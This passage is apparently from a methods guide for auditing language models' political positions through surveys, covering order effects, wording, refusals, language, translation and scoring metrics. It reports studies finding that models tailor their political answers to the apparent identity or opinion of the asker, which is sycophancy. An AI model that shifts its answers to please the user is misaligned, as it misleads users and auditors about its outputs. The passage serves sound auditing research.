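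The 2024 result has exceptions. In a ten-question comparison in *SocioBench* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B gave more concentrated answers than people did, while Qwen3-32B tended to give more uniform ones. Hu and colleagues found that base models predicted people's answers better on divisive questions, and instruction-tuned models did better where people agreed. An auditor should therefore not assume that the 2024 result describes current instruction-tuned models, but it is still a reasonable basis for caution about base models.

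Order effects, by contrast, have persisted. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions, repeating each version of a question 25 times. All nine models chose the same option more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than twenty times as often.

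This is a preference for the last option, whereas the census study found a preference for the letter A. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, says the size of the bias is well established but its direction is disputed. It reports that the bias remains even when a model is told that the order is random or asked to reason step by step. For hosted models that return only text, changing the order is the only remedy it describes as workable.

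### Changes in wording

Politically loaded words can change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The three closed models they tested did so in 4.2% of pairs overall.

Changes that people hardly notice also affect models' answers. When Rupprecht and colleagues replaced characters in the questions with random ones, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the steadiest models, gave exactly the same distribution of answers on only 52% of questions. The test is strict, since one different answer in 25 counts as a change and could be due to chance. But the type of change mattered, as the figure was 76% when the researchers only swapped neighbouring letters.

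The response biases that survey researchers find in people do not reliably predict those of models. People tend to favour early options in written surveys and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud, and these effects are usually modest. In a small Phi-3 model, however, Williams and colleagues found that reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a survey drops the "don't know" option, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the middle of the scale. Rupprecht and colleagues found a weak shift of this kind in some small models and almost none in the larger ones.

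The main result should come from the survey's own wording, and paraphrases can then show whether the result depends on that wording. A person should check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and adds no partisan terms. The number of answer options should also stay the same, because adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers towards the centre.

### Refusals and unusable answers

How an auditor treats refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are each asked the minimum wage question 100 times. Model X favours the increase 40 times, opposes it 10 times and refuses to answer 50 times. Model Y favours it 70 times and opposes it 30 times. If the auditor excludes refusals, X favours the increase more often than Y, by 80% to 70%. If the auditor insists on an answer and X's 50 refusals become 15 in favour and 35 against, X's support falls to 55%, below Y's.

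| Treatment of refusals | Support from X | Support from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 70% |
| Count each as half in favour | 65% | 70% |
| Force an answer | 55% | 70% |
| Report them separately | 80% of answers, with 50% refused | 70% of answers, with none refused |

X looks more favourable than Y if the auditor drops refusals, and less favourable if the auditor counts them as neutral or forces an answer. Reporting refusals separately is the best default because readers can see both how often the model refused and what it answered otherwise. Forcing an answer instead measures what the model chooses when pressed, and it doesn't always work. When Rupprecht and colleagues added a sentence telling models not to refuse, Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B refused more often on most topics.

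Dropping refusals can also hide a pattern. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A standard filter would have deleted these refusals before scoring. When the researchers left them in, none of seven bias-scoring tools detected the gap, and several made the North Korean group look less badly treated. In a political audit, refusals could similarly cluster on one issue or one side's proposals.

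*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) also counts a reply as a refusal if it discusses the question without taking a position. An issue audit is more informative if it records these hedges separately, because a balanced discussion gives the user more than a refusal does.

If the survey offers "don't know", its place in the list needs to vary too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that moving the "unknown" option changed whether the model answered at all on 7.8% of items. Using one fixed order changed the overall answer rate by only 0.21 points, so an average can hide changes on individual items.

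Software that extracts answers can introduce errors. In a second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues' filter initially missed 20 refusals because their "can't" had a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The mistake lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching classified 55% of written replies correctly, compared with 99% for a model they trained on about 1,000 labelled examples. Simple rules can be enough for replies that contain only a label. Rupprecht and colleagues' rules made no errors on the replies they checked by hand and did better than the language models they tried for the same task.

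Answers that the software can't read need their own category, separate from refusals. If the auditor asks again after a failure, the first attempt should stay in the record.

### A minimal protocol for one item

The steps below apply to one item and one model. The evidence supports varying the order and checking the written text, but the number of repeats and paraphrases is a judgement about cost. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) provides free software that automates many of these steps.

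1. Copy the survey's wording and options exactly. Ask the item in a new conversation, with no sample answer. Asking all the items together is cheaper, but earlier answers can then influence later ones.
2. Use both orders for a two-option item, and the original and reversed orders for a scale. For options with no natural order, rotate the list until each has appeared in every position.
3. For a base model, read the letter probabilities in each order. For an instruction-tuned model, collect at least 100 written choices at T = 1, divided equally between the orders. Do the same for a reasoning model, but let it finish its reasoning each time, and use its recommended temperature if it has one.
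4. Sort the output into valid answers, hedges, refusals and unreadable replies. Check a random sample by hand, including some from every category.
5. Repeat the item with four paraphrases. For models that can follow instructions, also collect 20 free replies, have at least two judge models classify them, and check a sample by hand.
6. Publish the average distribution over the orders, the result for each order and paraphrase, the free-text result, and the rates of hedges, refusals and unreadable replies. If the majority side changes with the order or paraphrase, record "no stable position".

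## Do the answers depend on who seems to be asking, and in which language?

Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues review earlier studies that found sycophancy on political questions when the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. They also review evidence that training on human feedback can make sycophancy worse. An auditor who keeps the question wording, option order and answer format the same can therefore still get a different result by adding an asker cue, or words that tell the model who is asking.

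### The asker experiment

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on the six models from their Pew comparison: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked three sets of questions without any cue about who was asking: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and the 1,540 Pew survey items. All six models leaned left on all three sets.

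They then took the 500 survey items that divided Democrats and Republicans most, together with the other two sets, and asked them under six conditions that differed only in an opening sentence about the asker. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In four others, the asker was a progressive Democrat, a university researcher who audits AI, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. The sixth condition had no opening sentence. The two phases produced 30,990 responses in total.

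| Asker | Share of the 500 items on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of each model's result with no cue |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14% or 15%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of the midpoint when a conservative Republican was asking. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2. The two think tanks had similar but smaller effects.

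Each model answered each question only once per condition, which is enough to draw conclusions about averages but not about single items. When Törnberg and Schimmel ran the three main conditions on the survey items three more times, the models usually gave the same answer every time, and the overall pattern held.

They also report that the conservative cue moved the models' answers eight times as far toward those of the asker's party as the progressive cue did. That ratio is unstable because the progressive effect is close to zero. On average across all four runs, the progressive cue brought the models no closer to Democrats' answers. The shares in the table are easier to interpret. The progressive cue moved them by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the conservative cue moved them by 28 to 62.

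### Accommodation, instruction or ceiling

Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the result as accommodation. On their account, a model infers who is asking even when the prompt doesn't identify them, and a typical audit prompt suggests that the asker is an academic who expects left-leaning answers. Part of the measured lean would then come from the model adjusting its answers to suit the auditor.

In one test of this, the models said which option the asker wanted to hear on each of the 30 most partisan items, then gave their own answer. With no cue about the asker, they named the option Democrats preferred 75% of the time and the one Republicans preferred 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one. In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher,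 pollster or similar figure, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that treats an answer as correct may also pick it as the one the asker wants to hear, so the test can't separate the model's own preference from its guess about the asker. The models also placed the likely asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's description of an asker may not reflect how it produces its answers.

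Another of Törnberg and Schimmel's tests counts against the strongest version of their account. They introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American answering a survey, or a retiree with a survey that had come in the mail. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an academic, the retiree should have changed the models' answers a lot. But the retiree and the ordinary American moved the models away from Democrats' answers by only about 0.03 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and the student made almost no difference. They point out that these askers may not seem neutral to a model, but the small shifts suggest that most of the lean doesn't depend on an academic asking.

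The models may also have treated the cue as an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all of it, for two reasons. First, the models predicted that the asker wanted a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no cue. Second, the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six), whereas models with firm positions should have shifted less.

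The second reason is not convincing. A model that starts further left must shift more to reach the same conservative answers, so the same correlation would appear if all six models were just following instructions. The Heritage Foundation condition is better evidence for accommodation, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" doesn't ask the model to play a role, yet it still moved answers to the right. A future experiment could state the asker's politics and then ask for the answer the model would give anyone. Any remaining shift would be harder to explain as instruction-following.

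The difference between the two cues could also be a ceiling effect. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of items can rise by at most 30 points but fall by 70 or more. The progressive cue moved models between a third and three quarters of the available distance, and the conservative cue moved them about 40% to 80%, depending on the model. As shares of the available distance, the two effects are much more alike. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that their correlations fit a ceiling, but they use the correlations to argue against a different explanation, that models resist conservative cues. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about who a model assumes is asking when the prompt gives no cue.

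Whatever the cause, one sentence about the asker reversed the audit's result. The result without a cue is still useful for comparing models, but the auditor should publish it alongside results for at least one asker on each political side.

### A user's identity and a user's opinion

Fu and colleagues separately tested how a user's political identity and stated opinion affect the responses of 13 models, 11 of them open-weight. For each of 450 policy dilemmas, the models commented on a short invented news report. The prompt also included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

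For three of the open-weight models, the table shows the difference between each model's average shift after right-wing cues and its average shift after left-wing cues.

| Model | Gap from the user's identity | Gap from the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 shifted its answers toward the user's identity but away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). An auditor who tested only stated opinions would wrongly conclude that Kimi K2.5 was hard to sway.

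When the prompt contained both the user's identity and an opinion, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, the answers sometimes shifted toward the user's identity. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b moved almost 7 points to the right when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion. The judges agreed less on these cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

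Shifts caused by identity may also be harder for users to notice. The judges found that 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt had no cue, compared with 38% when it included a stated opinion and 30% when it included an identity.

In this study, too, it is hard to tell whether the model was accommodating the user or obeying the prompt. The prompt described the task as writing an analysis for a user with the given background, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment.

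Assigning the model a political role doesn't stop its answers from shifting with cues about the user. In five models, an assigned role changed the starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those cues moved the answer. An auditor who tells a model to pretend to be a US voter, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, should therefore still vary the cues about who is asking.

### The language of the question

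Evidence on language is mixed. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found few differences between languages. Only six models answered consistently enough across changes in wording to compare. Those six showed no overall left-right difference between English and the other languages, although they supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

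The researchers then trained two small open-weight models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to take more left-wing or right-wing positions, using only English party manifestos. The positions the models learned in English carried over to the other four languages. But the models are now old, and all five languages are European and common in training data.

Language had larger effects on international disputes. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models to write letters, reports and other texts about 30 China-related and 30 US-related issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. On China-related issues, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%.

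Language affected the models' answers more than the developer's country did on many China-related issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while country had the larger effect on most US-related issues, such as US influence in Latin America. Averaged over all 60 issues, the two effects were similar, at 0.066 for language and 0.056 for country on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. The study included two models from each country, so it can't separate the effect of national origin from other differences between developers.

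Alali and colleagues found that models' answers tended to favour the country whose language the prompt used. They tested seven models on seven disputes between countries with different languages, and the stance in a model's answers reversed between languages in 36.7% of cases. On the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini's answers favoured Greece when prompted in Greek and Türkiye when prompted in Turkish. The researchers suggest that text in each language tends to favour its own country's side, but they could not examine the training data.

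Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the opposite pattern for some Chinese models. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the score measures agreement with one side of the dispute. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests this gap could reflect training on propaganda for foreign readers.

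Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language, but the data are too thin to support this. The published scores differ between languages for only 12 models, and for seven of those by a single question. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and an exact version of the same test, which suits so few questions better, gives p = 0.125. The differences between models are much clearer, with Llama 3.3 70B passing nine questions in both languages and DeepSeek R1 passing none in either.

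*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages. For every combination, the model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral texts fell between the model's own texts for and against. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%.

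Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral texts in each combination, each from a different prompt. This variation was just as large when the researchers removed random sampling, so the wording of the prompts probably caused it. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so an auditor can't correct for language by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

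Language may matter more when its speakers have a side in a dispute, which would explain why the European results differ from those on China and the Aegean. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Amayuelas and colleagues found some of the largest language effects on democracy and gender, and the pattern didn't match cultural differences between the languages' speakers better than chance.

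Spanish is a sensible second language for an audit of models' positions on American policy because millions of Americans speak it. The auditor should compare the English and Spanish answers with the same reference population, so that any change in the score comes from the model.

### When a translation error looks like a change of opinion

In Spanish, raising the minimum wage *a* 15 dollars means raising it to $15, while raising it *en* 15 dollars means raising it by $15. A translator who writes *en* instead of *a* turns a moderate proposal into an extreme one. If a model then supports it less in Spanish, the auditor could mistake the effect of the mistranslation for an effect of language.

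Alali and colleagues used machine translation, and the Russian prompt they print as an example asks roughly which side "came forward" in the war between Russia and Ukraine, instead of which side is justified. The error had no visible effect, since none of the models they tested in translation changed sides on that question. But they also translated the models' replies into English before classifying them, which could have introduced more errors. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can reverse the stance of a survey statement and can treat some parties less fairly than others.

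A second, independent translation is the best check on whether differences between languages come from the wording of the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests five models on the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, then on new machine translations of the English version. The new Spanish translation worded 55 of the 62 statements differently from the official one. Of the 13 differences between languages that were robust to the choice of statements in the official versions, 12 remained robust and in the same direction with the new translations.

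The researchers also checked all 62 Spanish statements for changes in meaning before looking at any answers. They flagged ten, and leaving these out didn't reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English. Some smaller results did depend on the translation, including one for Qwen-2.5 that changed direction. Depending on the language and scale, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places relative to English, though some of those models were nearly tied.

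Amayuelas and colleagues found that replacing one phrase with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral texts by 0.163 units on their scale, while changing the language moved them by 0.284. Translation choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole language effect, but they could explain a good part of it.

Suppose a model supports a $15 minimum wage in 80% of its English answers, 60% of its answers to one Spanish translation and 75% of its answers to another. The auditor can report that support was lower with both Spanish translations, but the size of the drop, 20 points or 5, depends on the translation. If support were 82% with the second translation, there would be no consistent language effect.

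An auditor should use the survey's official translation where one exists, add an independent one, and have bilingual people compare the meaning of each item before anyone sees the answers. The auditor should classify replies in their original language, using a judge that works equally well in both languages. Lim and Röttger checked their judge model against human labels, and its accuracy score was 0.81 for English and 0.80 for Chinese.

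### The number of calls

Testing every combination of these conditions quickly becomes expensive. With 100 items, four option orders, three paraphrases, three askers (none, progressive and conservative), two languages and five repeats, the number of calls per model is

100 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 36,000.

Auditing 30 models would take 1.08 million answers, or 36,000 per model. At the price Parikh paid for one-word answers, the whole audit would cost around $210. Survey questions are longer, though, and a single reasoning model that writes 1,000 tokens before each answer would produce 36 million tokens.

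The full design also spreads its calls badly. The main condition, which uses the survey's own wording in English with no asker cue, gets only 20 answers per item, well short of the 100 in the protocol for a single item. Unusual combinations, such as a paraphrased Spanish question from a conservative, also get 20.

Törnberg and Schimmel rarely got a different answer from a model when they repeated a question, while Amayuelas and colleagues found a lot of variation between prompts, so extra calls are usually more useful for testing new wordings than for repeating questions. To save calls, the auditor can also vary one condition at a time and test all the combinations on only a random fifth of the items.

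| Part of the audit | Calculation | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 100 items × 4 orders × 25 repeats | 10,000 |
| Four paraphrases | 100 × 4 orders × 4 paraphrases × 1 repeat | 1,600 |
| Progressive and conservative askers | 100 × 4 orders × 2 askers × 2 repeats | 1,600 |
| Spanish, in two translations | 100 × 4 orders × 2 translations × 2 repeats | 1,600 |
| All combinations, on 20 random items | 20 × 4 orders × 3 paraphrases × 3 askers × 2 languages × 1 repeat | 1,440 |
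| Total | | 16,240 |

This design needs 487,200 calls for 30 models, 55% fewer than the full design, and collects five times as many answers for the main condition. Items with two options have only two possible orders, so the auditor can halve the calls for these items in every row except the first. The first row keeps its 100 answers, split between two orders instead of four.

Eight answers per item for each asker are enough to estimate an average shift over 100 items, but not to show that a model changed its position on a single item, such as the minimum wage. If the majority answer to an item changes with the asker or the language, the auditor should collect 100 answers in that condition before reporting a reversal.

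The Spanish test should include every item because the effect of language varies by topic. Every instruction-tuned model should be tested with the asker cues because models differ so much in how they respond to them. Only the four base models can be tested without the cues.

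## How is the distance between a model and a population computed?

Each survey item has two response distributions, the model's and the public's. The opinion alignment score turns the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues introduced the formula in 2023, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

### The score for one item

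The score builds on the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), also known as the earth mover's distance. If each answer option holds a pile of earth as large as its share of the answers, WD is the least work needed to turn the model's piles into the public's. Work is the amount of earth moved times the number of options it moves past. For options in a fixed order, this has a simple formula:

WD = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(N − 1) − G(N − 1)|.

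Here N is the number of options, F(i) is the share of people who chose one of the first i options, and G(i) is the same share for the model. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when everyone chooses the option at one end and the model always chooses the one at the other end. The opinion alignment score is therefore

score = average over all items of [1 − WD / (N − 1)].

Suppose a survey question about raising the minimum wage has the options "strongly favour", "somewhat favour", "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose". The public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so its cumulative shares are 40%, 70% and 90%. Model A's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so its cumulative shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The absolute differences between the cumulative shares are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to a Wasserstein distance (WD) of 1.0. The score is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.667.

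| Respondent | Answers (%) | WD from the public | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, mostly opposed | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| Model B, always "somewhat favour" | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.733 |
| Uniform responder | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.5 | 0.833 |

The uniform responder expresses no opinion, yet it gets the best score. Model B is on the same side as 70% of the public, but a model that always gives the same answer can score at most 0.733 on this item. For such a model, WD is the average number of steps between its answer and each person's answer. That average is lowest at the median option, which Model B already chooses.

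The order of the options matters because some disagreements are larger than others. If everyone answered "strongly favour", a model that always said "somewhat favour" would score 0.667 and one that always said "strongly oppose" would score 0. A distance that ignores order would give both models the same score, so Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance (WD).

This advantage depends on the assumption that all neighbouring options are equally far apart, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of models' values across Europe, states explicitly. Moving from "strongly favour" to "somewhat favour" then counts as much as moving from "somewhat favour" to "somewhat oppose", although many people would consider the second change more important. An auditor can test how much this matters by doubling the weight of the middle step and checking whether the models' ranking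 changes.

A hedging option, such as "neither", has no obvious position on the scale. When the last option was a hedge, Santurkar and colleagues placed it at the average position of the other options. With four ordinary options numbered 1 to 4, the hedge would sit at 2.5. The ends of the scale are still three steps apart, so the auditor should divide the distance by 3 even though there are five options.

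### Options without an order

If a survey asks whether inflation, crime or immigration is the country's most important problem, the answers have no natural order, so WD would depend on the order in which the pollster listed them. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* estimates that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA are clearly ordered, but the original score treats every set as ordered.

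Total variation distance suits unordered options better. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, option by option, and equals the share of answers in one distribution that would have to change to match the other. Jensen-Shannon distance is another choice. The auditor averages the two distributions, computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each one from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two divergences. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.

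The choice of distance measure can reverse the ranking of two models. On the minimum wage item, the total variation distance from the public is 0.40 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B, and the Jensen-Shannon distances are almost the same (0.39 and 0.70). Model A is closer to the public on both measures, but Model B is closer on Wasserstein distance (WD). WD is the better choice here because the options are ordered, and Model B's answer is never more than two steps from anyone's. The uniform responder is closest to the public on all three measures.

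Several studies choose the distance measure based on whether a question's answer options are ordered. Ahnert and colleagues used total variation for the unordered options in two election surveys and Wasserstein distance (WD) for the ordered options in Pew questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which studies the models that score replies during training, used Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered items and WD for ordered ones, dividing each by its maximum so that both scores run from 0 to 1. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in 12 Asian countries and territories, relying mainly on two measures that ignore order, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance.

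Options that hardly anyone chooses can inflate Jensen-Shannon distance. Total variation is easier to explain and is probably the better default for a public audit. The auditor should classify each item as ordered or unordered before seeing any model's answers, and report the two types separately, since a value of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

### Comparing a model with groups

The uniform responder is a bigger problem when the auditor compares models with parties. Suppose Democrats split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% on the same item, and Republicans split 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. The table gives mean positions on a scale from 1 (strongly favour) to 4 (strongly oppose).

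| Respondent | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Mean position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.533 | 0.917 | 3.00 |
| Model B | 0.733 | 0.650 | 2.00 |
| Uniform responder | 0.700 | 0.917 | 2.50 |
| Democrats | 1 | 0.617 | 1.60 |
| Republicans | 0.617 | 1 | 2.75 |

The uniform responder scores closer to Republicans only because they are more evenly divided on this question. The same thing happens with Pew's real figures on the $15 minimum wage, which 87% of Democrats favoured and 72% of Republicans opposed. The uniform responder scores 0.63 with Democrats and 0.78 with Republicans. This is why, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn, models seem to match whichever groups have the most evenly divided answers.

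The auditor should therefore publish the uniform responder's score with each group beside the model's. Random answers would also score 0.917 with Republicans, so Model A's score is less impressive than it looks.

Hu and colleagues built this control into their score. They divide the model's total variation distance from people's answers by the uniform responder's distance, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means the model is as far from people's answers as the uniform responder is. Ten of their 45 models scored below 0 when predicting people's answers, and the best scored 40.8. With WD in place of total variation, Model A would get −100 and Model B −60 for matching the public. The formula fails when people split evenly across the options, because the divisor is zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform responder's average distance over a dataset.

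Interpreting a score also requires an estimate of the best score a model could realistically get. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured how far a random resample of survey respondents was from the original respondents on about 500 OpinionQA questions. The average WD was 0.031, compared with 0.178 for the uniform responder. They then had four base models predict the answers of 22 groups, using three ways of describing each group. The distances ranged from 0.138 to 0.209, and the uniform responder did better than the model in five of the 12 combinations of model and description.

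A model's score can also be compared with the score between two groups of people. On the example item, Democrats and Republicans score 0.617 with each other, while Model A scores 0.533 with Democrats, so Model A is further from Democrats than the average Republican distribution is. Without this comparison, a reader could easily take 0.533 to mean that the model agrees with Democrats about half the time.

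The score doesn't show the direction of a difference. Model A and the uniform responder are equally far from Republicans, but Model A opposes the increase more than Republicans do and the uniform responder opposes it less. The auditor can recover the direction by dropping the absolute value signs from the WD formula, which gives the model's mean position minus the group's. For Model A and the public, this is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, the same as WD, so the whole difference is a shift towards opposition. For Model B, it is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0, so the model has the same mean position as the public and its entire distance comes from never varying its answer.

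### Certainty is not agreement with a majority

A response distribution means something different for a model than for a population. A survey result of 62% in favour of a policy is the share of Americans who hold that view, whereas a model that answers "favour" 62% of the time is one system giving conflicting answers to the same question. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* likewise notes that repeated sampling captures randomness in a model's output, not differences between individuals.

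This affects which models score well. Suppose one model favours the $15 minimum wage in 99% of its answers and another in 55%. Compared with the 62% of Americans in favour, they score 0.63 and 0.93. Both favour the majority position, and the second scores higher mainly because its answers are more evenly split. Its higher score is not evidence that it understands or respects public opinion better.

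Santurkar and colleagues separated the two properties by also comparing each model with a sharpened version of a group's distribution, which puts nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. They concluded from this comparison that text-davinci-003 resembled typical liberals and moderates.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses only a model's most common answer, scores how similar it is to each person's answer, and averages the scores. The similarity is 1 when the two answers are identical and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. For a single item, this average equals the opinion alignment score of a model that always gives its most common answer. The method suits models whose answers rarely vary, but it favours middle options. If a public split 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% across four options, a model that always chose the second would score 0.533, while one that always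 chose the first would score 0.5, even though nine times as many people chose the first option as the second.

An audit can measure the spread of answers separately. Williams and colleagues divide the variance of the answers to each question by the square of the scale's length. On the minimum wage item, this gives 0.11 for both the public and Model A, 0.14 for the uniform responder, and 0 for Model B. Auditors can report this figure alongside the share of items on which the model's most common answer falls on the majority's side.

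### Three ways to place a model between left and right

The simplest summary of where a model stands overall is its mean position. The auditor puts every item on the same scale, with higher numbers further right, and averages the model's answers. This assumes that each item is coded in the right direction, that all steps on the scale are equal and that all items matter equally. Strong answers in opposite directions also cancel out, as they did for Gemma 3 1B on the Political Compass.

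Aldahoul and colleagues tried to detect such mixtures of strong views by coding every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79, and the models averaged 0.60, close to the figure for strong partisans. But with this coding the variance is 1 minus the square of the mean, so it contains no information that the mean lacks. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers were on one side, compared with about 73% for 0.79. They also broke the results down by issue, which is more informative.

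Another option is to count the items on which a model is closer to one party than to the other. Törnberg and Schimmel did this by calculating each model's WD from Democrats and from Republicans on every item. The result is easy to explain, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is left-wing. But an item counts the same whether the model is slightly closer to one party or much closer, which is one reason the share changed so much when they kept only the items that divide the parties most. A report also needs to give the uniform responder's share beside the model's, because the uniform responder's share is 50% only if each party is the more evenly divided one on half the items.

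To make the count less sensitive to near ties, the auditor can score each item as the model's distance from Republicans minus its distance from Democrats, divided by the distance between the parties. The score always lies between −1 (fully on the Republican side) and +1 (fully on the Democratic side). On the example item, Model A scores −1, the uniform responder −0.57 and Model B +0.22. The auditor still has to drop items on which the parties barely differ, because the divisor is then close to zero.

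The most elaborate summary is a map that researchers fit to people's answers and then place models on. Aldahoul and colleagues built their map of voters with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of items that captures the most variation between respondents. An item's weight is large if it divides voters along the main political line and close to zero if it is unrelated to that line. Applying the same weights to a model's answers gives its position. On this scale, the average strong Democrat is at about −3 and the average strong Republican is at +4.2.

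The map makes a score easy to interpret, but using it assumes that a model's answers on different issues are related in the same way as voters' answers. It also discards about two thirds of the variation in voters' answers. The choice of map can also determine the result. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models on a map of Congress based on 1,221 votes, but among the most liberal on the map of voters. Part of that reversal could come from the instructions, because the researchers told the models to act as legislators for the Congress map and as voters for the voter map.

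For a public audit, the share of items on which the model is closer to each party is a good headline figure because anyone can check it item by item. The normalised version shows whether near ties produced that result. A map is a useful supplement if the auditor also reports how many of the model's answers can be predicted correctly from its position on the map.

### How uncertain a score is

An alignment score depends on which items the auditor picks, which answers are sampled from the model and which people are surveyed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the first two sources of variation. The total variance of a score is the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part.

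Wang found that on mathematics and coding tests, variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. The reverse is likely in a survey audit, because models often repeat the same answer to an opinion question. Adding questions would then improve precision more than repeating them.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about a model's politics, and treating them as if they were can make a score look far too precise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free Python library for comparing models, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this clustering by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

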